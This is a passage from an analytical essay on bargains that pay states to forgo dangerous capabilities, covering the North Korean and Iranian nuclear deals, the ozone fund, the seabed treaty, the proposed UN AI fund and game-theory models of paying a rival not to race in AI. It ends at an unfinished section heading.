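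Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. An encyclopedia article, *Agreed Framework*, says US officials dated this programme to the mid- or late 1990s. It quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department, as saying the United States knew of the cheating from 1998. The freeze covered only the plutonium sites, but the framework also required North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which both countries renounced enrichment.

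In October 2002 an American envoy confronted North Korean officials about the programme. The Americans said the officials admitted to it, but North Korea later denied this. KEDO stopped delivering oil the next month. In December North Korea ended the freeze and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

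It is hard to say which side broke the deal first. American deliveries were late before the enrichment programme came to light, but the framework gave 2003 only as a target date for the reactors, and slow construction is a different kind of failure from a secret weapons programme. Stopping the oil in 2002 punished North Korea for enrichment, which was still years from producing a bomb, but gave it a reason to restart the plutonium programme, which was much closer to producing one.

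### Iran, 2015

By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could have made enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in two or three months. That July it reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, known by its initials as the JCPOA. The main limits were these:

- Iran would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years.
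- For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67%, enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90% used in weapons.
- It would keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, also for 15 years. To meet this limit it shipped about 11 tons to Russia.
- It would fill the core of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete, so that it could not produce plutonium there.

These steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb to about a year. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed the steps, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted most of the sanctions they had imposed over the nuclear programme. Iran regained access to money frozen abroad, and the US Treasury estimated that about $50 billion of it was usable. Iran's oil exports recovered and its economy grew by more than 12% in the following year.

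Trade with Western companies grew more slowly, because many banks still feared American penalties. Dolzikova points out in *The Nuclear Question* that the United States has built up sanctions on Iran since 1979, many of them over human rights or terrorism. The deal left those in place.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. According to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, his administration objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. The restored sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by more than half and set off its worst economic crisis in forty years. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year while European governments tried to keep some trade going. It then exceeded them step by step, and by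 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%.

Talks on a new deal began in April 2025. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in before the fighting ended twelve days later. The UN sanctions returned in September. International inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel's attack began. As of November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

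Another round of talks failed in February 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on the 28th. After a ceasefire in April, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June. Davenport (2026) sets out its terms in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on its own soil under inspection. The United States promised to end all its sanctions, and both sides agreed not to attack each other. They left the future of enrichment to a final agreement, due within 60 days.

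The ceasefire broke down two weeks later. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that there were no direct talks in early December 2026, mainly because Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade before any meeting. The Trump administration had said it would not make concessions just to get a meeting.

### Why each deal failed

The Ukrainian deal was weak because Russia, one of the states giving the assurances, was also the state most likely to attack. Better inspections or faster payments would not have saved the deal, since Ukraine had disarmed on time and Russia had supplied the fuel. Russia was poor and weak in 1994, but by 2014 it had rebuilt much of its army and wanted to stop Ukraine from moving closer to the European Union, and the memorandum set no penalty for an attack.

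Late delivery of the promised benefits gave North Korea more reason to keep another route to a bomb, and signs of cheating made Congress less willing to fund the deal, which led to more delays. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether its leaders began enrichment as insurance against a broken promise or had meant to cheat from the start. If it was insurance, faster delivery might have saved the deal.

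The Iranian deal failed because the state providing the benefits changed its government. Iran's nuclear programme gave the United States no new reason to leave between 2016 and 2018, but the new president had campaigned against the deal. When Joe Biden's administration later tried to revive it, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president, and Biden could not give one. The Senate had not ratified the 2015 deal or either of the 1994 agreements, so all three rested largely on decisions that a later president could reverse.

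In June 2026, seeking a firmer deal, Iran's foreign ministry said that it would ask the Security Council to endorse any final agreement and would "learn from past experience", as Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) reports. But the United States had left the 2015 deal even though the Security Council had endorsed it.

These causes can also combine. The Agreed Framework collapsed under George W. Bush, whose administration was more hostile to it than Clinton's had been. Iran now also faces a version of Ukraine's problem, because the country offering it benefits has bombed it twice. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that military action followed or interrupted the talks in 2025 and February 2026. In Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026), the Middle East specialist Sanam Vakil asked whether the United States could offer credible assurances against further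 strikes. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

### Frozen programmes and surrendered warheads

Restraint is reversible if a state can resume what it gave up fairly quickly and cheaply. North Korea's freeze was highly reversible. Within about two months of expelling the inspectors, it had restarted its small reactor, and it soon began extracting plutonium from the stored fuel rods. Ukraine could not reverse its disarmament in 2014. It had sent its warheads to Russia, which had dismantled them, and it could not make new ones soon enough to help.

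Iran's restraint fell between the other two in how easily it could be reversed. Iran could not easily recover the uranium it had shipped abroad or the reactor core it had filled with concrete. But it had put most of its spare centrifuges in storage and its scientists still knew how to build better ones, so it could make up the lost uranium within a few years. It now has about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as 11 weapons if enriched further, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026).

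A state that can restart its programme has leverage, because the other side has something to lose by breaking the deal. This gives Iran one reason to refuse to send its uranium abroad, as its security chief did again in November 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Iran could re-enrich uranium that it had diluted at home, but it would have to start again from much less if it shipped the uranium to another country. The other side prefers shipment, since it may have to provide benefits indefinitely to a state that can restart its programme at any time. Iran's leverage did not stop the Trump administration from leaving the deal in 2018. The administration knew that Iran could resume enrichment, but expected economic pressure to force it to accept stricter terms.

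Benefits can be reversible too. A president can restore sanctions with a signature, and a supplier can stop the next shipment of oil, but reactor fuel already delivered is hard to take back. Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel worked partly because each side delivered in stages, and what it delivered was lasting. Its exchange of warheads for security was much less balanced, because Ukraine gave up the warheads permanently in return for a promise that Russia could break at any time.

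A state's decision to hold back from AI may become harder to reverse each year, even if the state destroys nothing. If catching up gets harder with delay, as it did in Sytsma's simulations, a state could start out able to resume, much as Iran was, and after a decade be closer to Ukraine's position.

### What the payers got for their money

Defenders of these deals argue that a bargain can be worth making even if it ends badly. Each deal secured years of restraint at a small direct cost to those who paid for it.

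| Deal | Restraint obtained | What the payers spent |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | All of about 1,900 strategic warheads gone by 1996, and none since | Fuel containing 100 tons of uranium, and at least $175 million for dismantling |
| North Korea | No plutonium production at the frozen sites for eight years | About $400 million from the United States, mostly for oil, and roughly $1.5 billion on the unfinished reactors, mostly from South Korea and Japan |
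| Iran | About three and a half years within the main limits | Little public money, since most of the benefit came from Iran's own frozen funds and renewed trade |

North Korea offers a surprisingly strong case for such deals. In 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency told Congress that the two larger reactors, if finished, would produce about 275 kg of plutonium a year, enough for at least 30 bombs. They stood idle for so long that they decayed, and North Korea never completed them. The freeze, for which the United States paid about $50 million a year, was reversible in principle, but it permanently removed what might have been the largest part of the programme.

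Critics of the deal reply that North Korea used the same years to start enriching uranium, and that the payments rewarded a government for threatening its neighbours. Opponents of the Iranian deal objected that its main limits would have expired between 2025 and 2030 anyway. Both criticisms have some merit, but they have to be weighed against the alternatives. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, but left inspectors unable to verify what had become of its uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that military attacks can set back Iran's programme but cannot remove its ability to build a bomb, and that a verifiable agreement with clear benefits for Iran has the best chance of dissuading it from building one.

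The deals look less favourable from the recipients' side. Iran had a little over two years of broad sanctions relief before the United States withdrew. North Korea received several million tons of oil and the foundations for two reactors. Ukraine got fuel and money to dismantle its nuclear arsenal, but these could not replace the protection from Russia that it had most wanted.

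## International funds: the ozone treaty, the deep seabed and the proposed UN fund for AI

The Ukrainian, North Korean and Iranian deals each depended on a few governments' year-to-year decisions. An international fund collects money from many countries under standing rules, so recipients rely less on any single payer. The most successful example paid developing countries to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A plan to share the wealth of the deep seabed has gone much worse. Since 2024 the United Nations has been trying to set up a fund for AI.

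### Paying countries to give up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the 1970s chemists worked out that CFCs drift up and break down the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC use. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply but no firm promise of money, and China and India stayed out. Both expected to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of households, and the CFCs in them could have cancelled out the cuts made elsewhere. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the treaty's members agreed in London to create a Multilateral Fund.

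*Article 10*, the treaty's financial clause as published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), sets out the Fund's terms. Richer members contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues. Their contributions must come on top of existing aid and meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. When a refrigerator factory switches to another coolant, for example, the Fund can pay for new equipment, patent licences and retraining, minus whatever the new process saves. In 1995 the Fund's committee decided to pay nothing for production lines installed after July of that year, so that nobody could build one just to collect money for converting it. An AI bargain would need a similar rule, because a state could announce an AI programme just to be paid for stopping it.

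Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that approves projects. The full membership sets the budget, by consensus if possible. If members can't agree, the budget needs two-thirds of all votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither the payers nor the recipients can impose terms on the other.

The Fund's budget was $240 million for its first three years and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Its budgets total more than $5 billion. By 2010 developing countries had stopped making and using CFCs, apart from small exemptions for products such as asthma inhalers. The world has cut its use of ozone-depleting substances by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the planet to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

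Members have since extended the bargain to other chemicals. Developing countries must end nearly all use of HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, by 2030. A 2016 amendment added HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Most developing countries must cut these to 20% of their starting level by 2045, again with the Fund's help.

### How recipients can answer a missed payment

The ozone treaty lets developing countries appeal if they receive too little help, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members nobody to appeal to when suppliers delivered too little. UNEP's *Article 5* sets out the ozone treaty's terms in paragraphs 5 to 7. According to paragraph 5, developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promised funding and technology transfer. Under paragraph 6, a developing country that has taken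 all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. All the members must then consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. Under paragraph 7, nobody may start proceedings against the country for breaking the rules until that meeting, or for longer if the members agree.

The protection is limited, because a country cannot release itself from its obligations and the members may reject its excuse. But they decide by the same double majority that governs the Fund, so the donors cannot reject the excuse without support from most of the developing countries voting. Under the clause, the members also consider the donors' own record, and a missed payment counts as a possible reason for the recipient's failure.

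The recipients' strongest leverage was the damage they could still do to the ozone layer. Developing countries' use of the controlled chemicals had risen by 54% by the time the treaty's members met in 1993, according to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. UNEP's head, Elizabeth Dowdeswell, told them the increase required "bold decisions on additional assistance". The treaty gave developing countries some reason to increase their use, because it based their later limits on their average consumption from 1995 to 1997. To limit that growth, it capped their consumption of the main CFCs at 0.3 kg per person.

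Donors also had leverage. The Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants, but it released the money in yearly instalments, after auditors had confirmed that production was falling. Each side could therefore respond to a broken promise before it had handed over much.

### Why the donors kept paying

Countries did not always pay their contributions under the ozone treaty. An official warned in 1994 that "keeping contributions coming in" was a continuing challenge, according to UNEP's *Report of the 6th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Former Soviet republics whose economies had collapsed owed much of the missing money. Most of the large donors, however, kept paying through many changes of government.

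It helped that the sums were small, with the American share of the latest budget at roughly $70 million a year. When the United States joined the treaty, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the country, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be more than a hundred times the cost. Those benefits depended partly on what other countries did, because CFCs thin the ozone layer worldwide wherever they are released, so a donor that stopped paying would have exposed its own citizens to the harm.

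Money from the fund was only part of the reason to join the ozone treaty. Substitutes turned out to be cheaper than many people had predicted, and some chemical companies that had sold CFCs could sell the replacements. Countries that stayed outside the treaty also faced a ban on trading the controlled chemicals with its members.

Cheating could also be detected from a distance. Air-sampling stations picked up an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012, and scientists traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. No comparable instrument can detect AI training.

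Other differences limit how far the Fund's experience applies to AI. The donors gave up the same chemicals before the recipients did, whereas an adopting state would pay others to forgo advanced AI while continuing to use it. Ozone payments ended once a factory had been converted, but payments for holding back from AI would keep growing. CFCs also had almost no effect on the balance of power. China grew far stronger relative to the donors between 1991 and 2010, but for reasons unconnected with the treaty, and the donors could never ignore the recipients' emissions.

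The donors were careful not to set a precedent. The United States insisted on the last paragraph of Article 10, under which the arrangement is "without prejudice" to future ones on other environmental issues.

### The deep seabed: sharing an industry that did not exist

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the ocean floor beyond national waters belong to everyone. Potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese are scattered across parts of it, and many expected mining to begin within a couple of decades. Only a few industrial countries would have the equipment, and developing countries wanted to settle how to divide the proceeds before those few took the best sites.

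They largely got their way in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which declared the deep seabed and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind". No state could claim any of it. An International Seabed Authority would issue mining contracts, collect payments and distribute the proceeds, with particular regard to poorer countries. The main terms were generous to states without a mining industry:

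- A company applying for a site had to survey an area big enough for two mines of equal value. The Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company of its own.
- Companies had to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market. Developing countries using a reserved site could claim the same right.
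- Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half of it with interest-free loans.
- Miners would pay 5% of the value of their metal, rising to 12% after ten years of production. Alternatively, they could pay a lower charge plus a share of profits that could reach 70%.

The Reagan administration refused to sign the convention, objecting above all to the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production and the voting rules. Britain and West Germany stayed out too. The United States had already passed a law in 1980 that let it license its own companies to mine the deep seabed, and several industrial states agreed to respect one another's claims. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries. It promised them a share, but the states with the money and technology to mine had not joined.

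The two sides renegotiated, and an agreement adopted in July 1994 rewrote the seabed terms before the convention took effect that November. It removed the duty to transfer technology, the production limits, the fixed payment rates and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. Developing countries would instead seek the technology on the open market or through joint ventures. Groups of states with particular interests, including the largest consumers of the metals and the largest investors, gained the power to block decisions in the Authority's council. The agreement also reserved a council seat for the United States if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved American membership.

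Defenders of the 1994 agreement argue that developing countries gave up little of value. Metal prices had fallen, companies had lost interest in mining the seabed, and a share of proceeds from an industry that nobody would finance was worth nothing. The agreement also brought nearly all the major economies under common rules. Critics say it broke a bargain, because the states with the technology had stayed out of the treaty until the others dropped the terms those states disliked. Both accounts fit the events. Developing countries had won the vote in 1982, but they could not withhold anything the industrial states needed.

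The Authority has issued about 30 contracts for exploration, but its members entered 2026 without having agreed on rules for commercial mining or on the royalties miners would pay. One prominent proposal would set royalties at 2% of the metal's value, rising to 6%, about half the 1982 rates. African governments have objected that this is far too little. At 6%, a mine producing metal worth $2 billion a year would pay $120 million, or about $700,000 for each of the Authority's roughly 170 members.

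The United States may now bypass the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under the 1980 law, including for areas beyond any country's waters. Within days, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been exploring under contracts with the Authority, applied for an American permit. In January 2026 the US ocean agency NOAA merged the exploration and mining applications into one process, which shortens the route to commercial production. China and many other governments say that mining without the Authority's approval would break international law.

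The 1980 law imposed a tax of less than 1% on the value of seabed minerals, to build a fund for sharing with other countries. The tax lapsed in 1990, when there had still been no mining to tax. Trump's order asked officials to study whether an international "benefit-sharing mechanism" would be feasible, so sharing could return, but on terms that the United States would set.

Unlike seabed mining in 1982, AI is already an industry with growing profits, so recipients can at least see what they are bargaining over. But most of the gains that would justify a large transfer are still in the future, as those from seabed mining were then. A government that promises a fixed share before knowing how much it will cost may try to renegotiate once it finds out.

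### The UN's proposed fund for AI

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023, proposed a global AI fund in its final report in September 2024. The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide". That month governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, and asked Guterres for ways to pay for such work through voluntary contributions.

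The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. It sorts countries into five levels of AI development. Those at the lowest level have little computing power, unreliable electricity and few trained people. The fund would help a group of them reach the next level within two to four years, with basic computing facilities, local data, trained staff and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

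Governments and charities would supply most of the money, and the report suggests several ways to add to it. Technology companies could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require transactions worth between $6 trillion and $30 trillion. Creditors could cancel debts if the debtor spent the money on AI instead. Other proposals from outside the UN would have AI companies commit part of their future profits.

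Vaccine funding provides the most useful idea for holding payers to their promises. Donor governments made legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges. The vaccine alliance Gavi got the money at once, which nearly doubled its funding in its first five years under the scheme. If a donor later stops paying, the arrangements that protect bondholders absorb the loss first, and the vaccines have already reached the children. The UN report suggests similar bonds for AI. They would help if a payer lost interest as it grew stronger, but only up to the amount that donors had legally committed beforehand.

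Recipients would have less control over the AI fund than they have over the ozone fund. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and others, including recipients' representatives, would guide the AI fund's decisions. The plan does not guarantee equal votes and has no provision like Article 5 of the ozone treaty. Contributions are voluntary, so donors would have no obligation to give.

In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the fund's target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Nine months later the fund was still a proposal. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, raised it again on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to allAfrica (2026). The summit's closing statement urged governments, companies and foundations to invest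 more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The UN already runs a smaller fund for AI governance and other digital projects. It attracted $8.6 million in commitments between its launch in 2023 and March 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The AI fund's target is about 350 times that amount. It is also a bad time to raise money. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN itself faced "imminent financial collapse" because members had not paid their dues, and *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes a sharp fall in foreign aid at the same time.

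### What the United States and China offer

The two leading AI powers prefer to make their own offers. In September 2024 the Biden administration and eight American companies announced a partnership worth more than $100 million to give developing countries computing power, training and local data. The Trump administration has emphasized sales. Under a July 2025 order, it promotes packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, with loans and guarantees to help buyers pay.

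American officials are also wary of any UN body with authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

China presents itself as the more generous partner. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024 and promised training courses for officials from developing countries. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke of "joint contribution and shared benefits" (China Daily, 2026). In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts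 Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare such offers to foreign aid that states use to compete with their rivals. They argue that earlier sharing schemes, in global health and in space, rarely reduced imbalances of power, and that poorer countries may have to choose between an American and a Chinese supplier. Dennis and colleagues add that a powerful state could use the benefits to pressure recipients into policies they would otherwise reject. Competition could also help recipients, since a country with two offers can ask for better terms. But a supplier competing for customers has little reason to demand that they use less AI.

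### No restraint asked, and far too little to buy it

None of these programmes asks recipients to hold back from AI. The UN fund would instead reward AI development, because its suggested milestones include building computing facilities and training AI specialists. Its references to human rights and common standards concern how countries use AI. The American and Chinese offers are meant to spread each country's technology. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could tie benefits to compliance with safety rules, but the UN plan includes no such condition.

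The sums would be far too small for such a bargain in any case. Suppose a group of poor countries with a combined output of $1 trillion, somewhat less than that of all the least developed countries, gave up AI and grew at 2% a year. The table applies the price formula and the growth rates for adopting states from the first section.

| Growth with AI | Group's lost income in the first year | Group's lost income in the tenth year |
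|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | $15 billion | $190 billion |
| 5.3% | $33 billion | $460 billion |
| 20% | $180 billion | $5 trillion |

If the UN raised its full $3 billion and spent it over three years, the $1 billion a year would cover a fifteenth of the group's first-year loss at the lowest growth rate, and about a two-hundredth of its tenth-year loss. The formula generously assumes that these countries could have grown as fast as anyone else with AI. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found that access alone does not ensure that a country benefits. Models often work poorly in less common languages, and countries also need expertise and relevant data. If weak infrastructure limited the group to a tenth of the extra growth, its lost income would still be about $18 billion in the tenth year at the lowest rate.

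The proposed fund also targets the countries whose restraint matters least for safety, because states without reliable electricity or a national AI strategy cannot build frontier AI. The countries that might build it are richer and would cost far more to compensate, and the fund's plan leaves financing them to development banks and private investors.

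## A formal model of paying a rival not to race

When a state could build frontier AI itself, paying it to hold back means paying a rival to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to work out when such a bargain can hold without a court or government to enforce it. The title alludes to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stafford and Trager found that a leader can sometimes keep a rival out of a race by sharing technology when a promise of money would fail.

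### The rules of the race

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. The gap between them is the number of discoveries about AI by which the leader is ahead. Both could race towards transformative AI, meaning AI that would change economies and the balance of power as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Neither knows how many more discoveries that will take. Each round has four steps:

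1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research has a chance ν of making a discovery. It also has a chance φ of causing an accident, which costs both states λ.
3. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state already knew has a chance θ of bringing transformative AI. If it does, the race ends with that round.
4. The state that is ahead can give the other some or all of the discoveries it lacks.

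Every discovery produces a benefit of α per round. If only one state has the discovery, it collects the full benefit, and if both have it, each gets half. These benefits continue forever, even after the race ends. The first state to reach transformative AI also gains τ in every later round, while the other loses κ. Both states discount the future, so a payoff one round later counts for a fraction δ of its value today.

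Without a deal, the two states race. Either both do research until one wins, or a state that falls far enough behind gives up for good. Which happens depends largely on the value of ordinary discoveries. If that value is high enough, research is worthwhile even for a state with almost no chance of winning.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the race restarts and the two states never cooperate again, a kind of threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

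Both states can gain from the arrangement. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer because only the leader is trying out new technology. The model assumes that shared discoveries cause no accidents, since the leader has already tested them.

### The gap has to be the right size

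Stafford and Trager describe a Hopeless Laggard effect, in which a deal is easiest when the laggard is far behind and has little hope of winning. They show that this effect holds only if ordinary discoveries are not too valuable. A distant laggard may then drop out without any payment. If it would keep going for the ordinary benefits, the leader may still share technology to protect itself from the laggard's accidents.

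When ordinary discoveries are worth more, a distant laggard always prefers racing to getting nothing, but it poses too little threat for the leader to share. The leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to have a real chance of winning, but a laggard that is too close would rather race than accept. A deal is therefore possible only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which the authors call the Goldilocks effect. If ordinary discoveries are worth even more, no gap allows a deal.

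The authors illustrate the Goldilocks effect with these numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth today of a payoff of 1 in the next round | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a round of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new discovery brings transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected cost to each state of one state's accidents per round | 0.25 |
| α | Total benefit of one discovery per round | 0.9 |
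| τ | Winner's gain per round | 1 |
| κ | Loser's penalty per round | 4 |

Both states cooperate at a gap of 2. The laggard breaks the deal at a gap of 1, and the leader breaks it at a gap of 3 or more.

The rules of the model help to explain why. A laggard that raced to the end would win about 35% of the time from a gap of 1, 24% from a gap of 2 and 17% from a gap of 3. The difference between winning and losing is 5 per round forever, which has a present value of about 100 at this discount factor. The laggard prefers a 35% chance of that gain to free technology. Whenever the leader shares a discovery, it gives up 0.45 per round forever, a present value of about 9. Once the laggard is three discoveries behind, it poses too little danger to justify that loss.

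In this example, if the loser's penalty falls from 4 to 1, no deal is possible at any gap. The laggard has less to gain from racing and would now let the leader win however close the two were. But the leader also has less to fear from a race, so it has no reason to pay the laggard and keeps its discoveries to itself.

Stafford and Trager derived the Goldilocks result partly by proof and partly by computing many cases. The result holds only when discoveries come fairly often, each has only a small chance of bringing transformative AI, and the stakes of the race are high. The model's numbers are not estimates for any real pair of countries, and there is no standard unit for measuring AI knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release agreed milestones on a schedule.

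Partial progress in AI is valuable, unlike an unfinished bomb. In the model, this makes a laggard less likely to drop out of the race without being paid, and it can make any agreement harder to reach.

### Why a promise of cash can unravel

Stafford and Trager also studied a version in which the leader pays the laggard in money. The laggard still stays out of the race but learns nothing from the leader, so each discovery the leader makes widens the gap. As the gap widens, the leader has less to fear from a race, and the most it would pay falls. If the laggard would eventually be too far behind to race at all, it can foresee from the start that the leader will then be able to stop paying without consequences.

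As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the gap starts at 1 and the leader makes exactly one discovery a year. The laggard would give up racing for good at a gap of 4. The leader pays at the end of each year if the laggard has stayed out all year. Finding the outcome requires working backwards from the last year in which the laggard could still race.

| Gap at the start of the year | If the laggard stays out this year | Does the leader pay at the end of it? | What the laggard therefore does |
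|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The gap reaches 4 and the laggard can no longer usefully race | No, because there is no race left to prevent | Races |
| 2 | The gap reaches 3, where the laggard will race anyway | No, because paying would not prevent the race | Races |
| 1 | The gap reaches 2, where the laggard will race anyway | No, for the same reason | Races |

The deal collapses in the first year, although the leader would have needed it until the end of the third. Paying at the start of each year wouldn't help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

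Now suppose the leader pays in technology. Each year it makes a discovery and hands over an older one, which brings the gap back to 1. The gap never reaches 4, so there is no final year from which to work backwards. If sharing was worthwhile for the leader in the first year, it is worthwhile in every later year until transformative AI arrives. The laggard can still punish a broken promise because each payment keeps it able to race.

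Stafford and Trager mention, but do not model, giving the laggard access to the leader's AI systems. Such a deal could also break down. If the laggard learned little about building such systems, the gap would widen much as it does with cash, and the leader could cut off access once it no longer feared a race.

The threat behind the technology deal also has a weakness, because after a missed transfer both states would usually do better to revive the deal than to race until the end. If each expects the other to forgive, the prospect of a permanent race may not deter a breach. Under the Agreed Framework, the United States kept delivering oil to North Korea for years after it first saw signs of cheating, which suggests that real governments are less predictable than a grim trigger.

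### How fast a power shift has to be

The unravelling of cash payments is an example of Fearon's commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gave a general condition under which a shift in power makes bargaining fail.

Suppose two sides divide something worth 1 in every round, such as the income from a territory. With future rounds discounted by a factor of δ per round, the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Either side can use force to secure an expected share of the stream, but using force destroys some of its value. Let M1(t) and M2(t) be the expected values that sides 1 and 2 could secure by force from round t onwards. Side 1 is growing stronger.

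To keep the peace, side 1 must offer side 2 at least M2(t), which is what side 2 could get by fighting now. Side 1 can give up the whole of the current round, worth 1. From the next round onwards it will never accept less than M1(t+1), because it could then get that much by force. The most it can credibly promise is therefore 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]. If this is less than M2(t), side 2 fights while it still can. Rearranged, the condition for bargaining to fail is:

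δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left-hand side measures how much power shifts towards side 1 in a single round. The right-hand side is the amount the two sides save by not fighting. A deal becomes impossible when the shift is larger than the saving.

The condition is simpler if the winner of a war takes everything that is left and both sides are very patient. Let d be the fraction of the value that war destroys, and Δ the increase in the rising side's chance of winning from one round to the next. Bargaining then fails if Δ(1 − d) > d, so a bargain can survive a faster shift in power when war is more destructive. If war would destroy a tenth of the value, bargaining fails when the shift is just over 11 percentage points. If war would destroy a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

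Powell shows that the same mechanism appears in models of coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. An AI race fits the model if each side can secure an expected share of the gains by racing, and if accidents and duplicated effort waste some of those gains. As a rough guide, suppose a race would destroy a fifth of what there is to divide, which puts the limit at 25 points. A breakthrough that cut the laggard's chance of winning from 35% to 5% before it could respond would exceed that limit. A decline of three points a year over a decade would also bring its chance down to 5%, but no single year's drop would exceed the limit.

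Powell's condition identifies when a bargain breaks down, but the laggard can do badly even if the bargain survives. A slow decline weakens its bargaining position every year, so it may keep accepting smaller payments until they are worth very little.

The condition is also a generous test for cash payments, because it assumes the rising side can hand over everything it has today in return for peace today. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can take the money and then do research anyway, so a deal can fail even when each step in the power shift is modest.

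Powell adds that a state may attack if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent deterrence might "drive us to war". A leader in AI could similarly decide that sabotaging a rival's data centres was cheaper than paying the rival indefinitely. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage out of their model and suggest them for later work.

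### When cash is enough, or better

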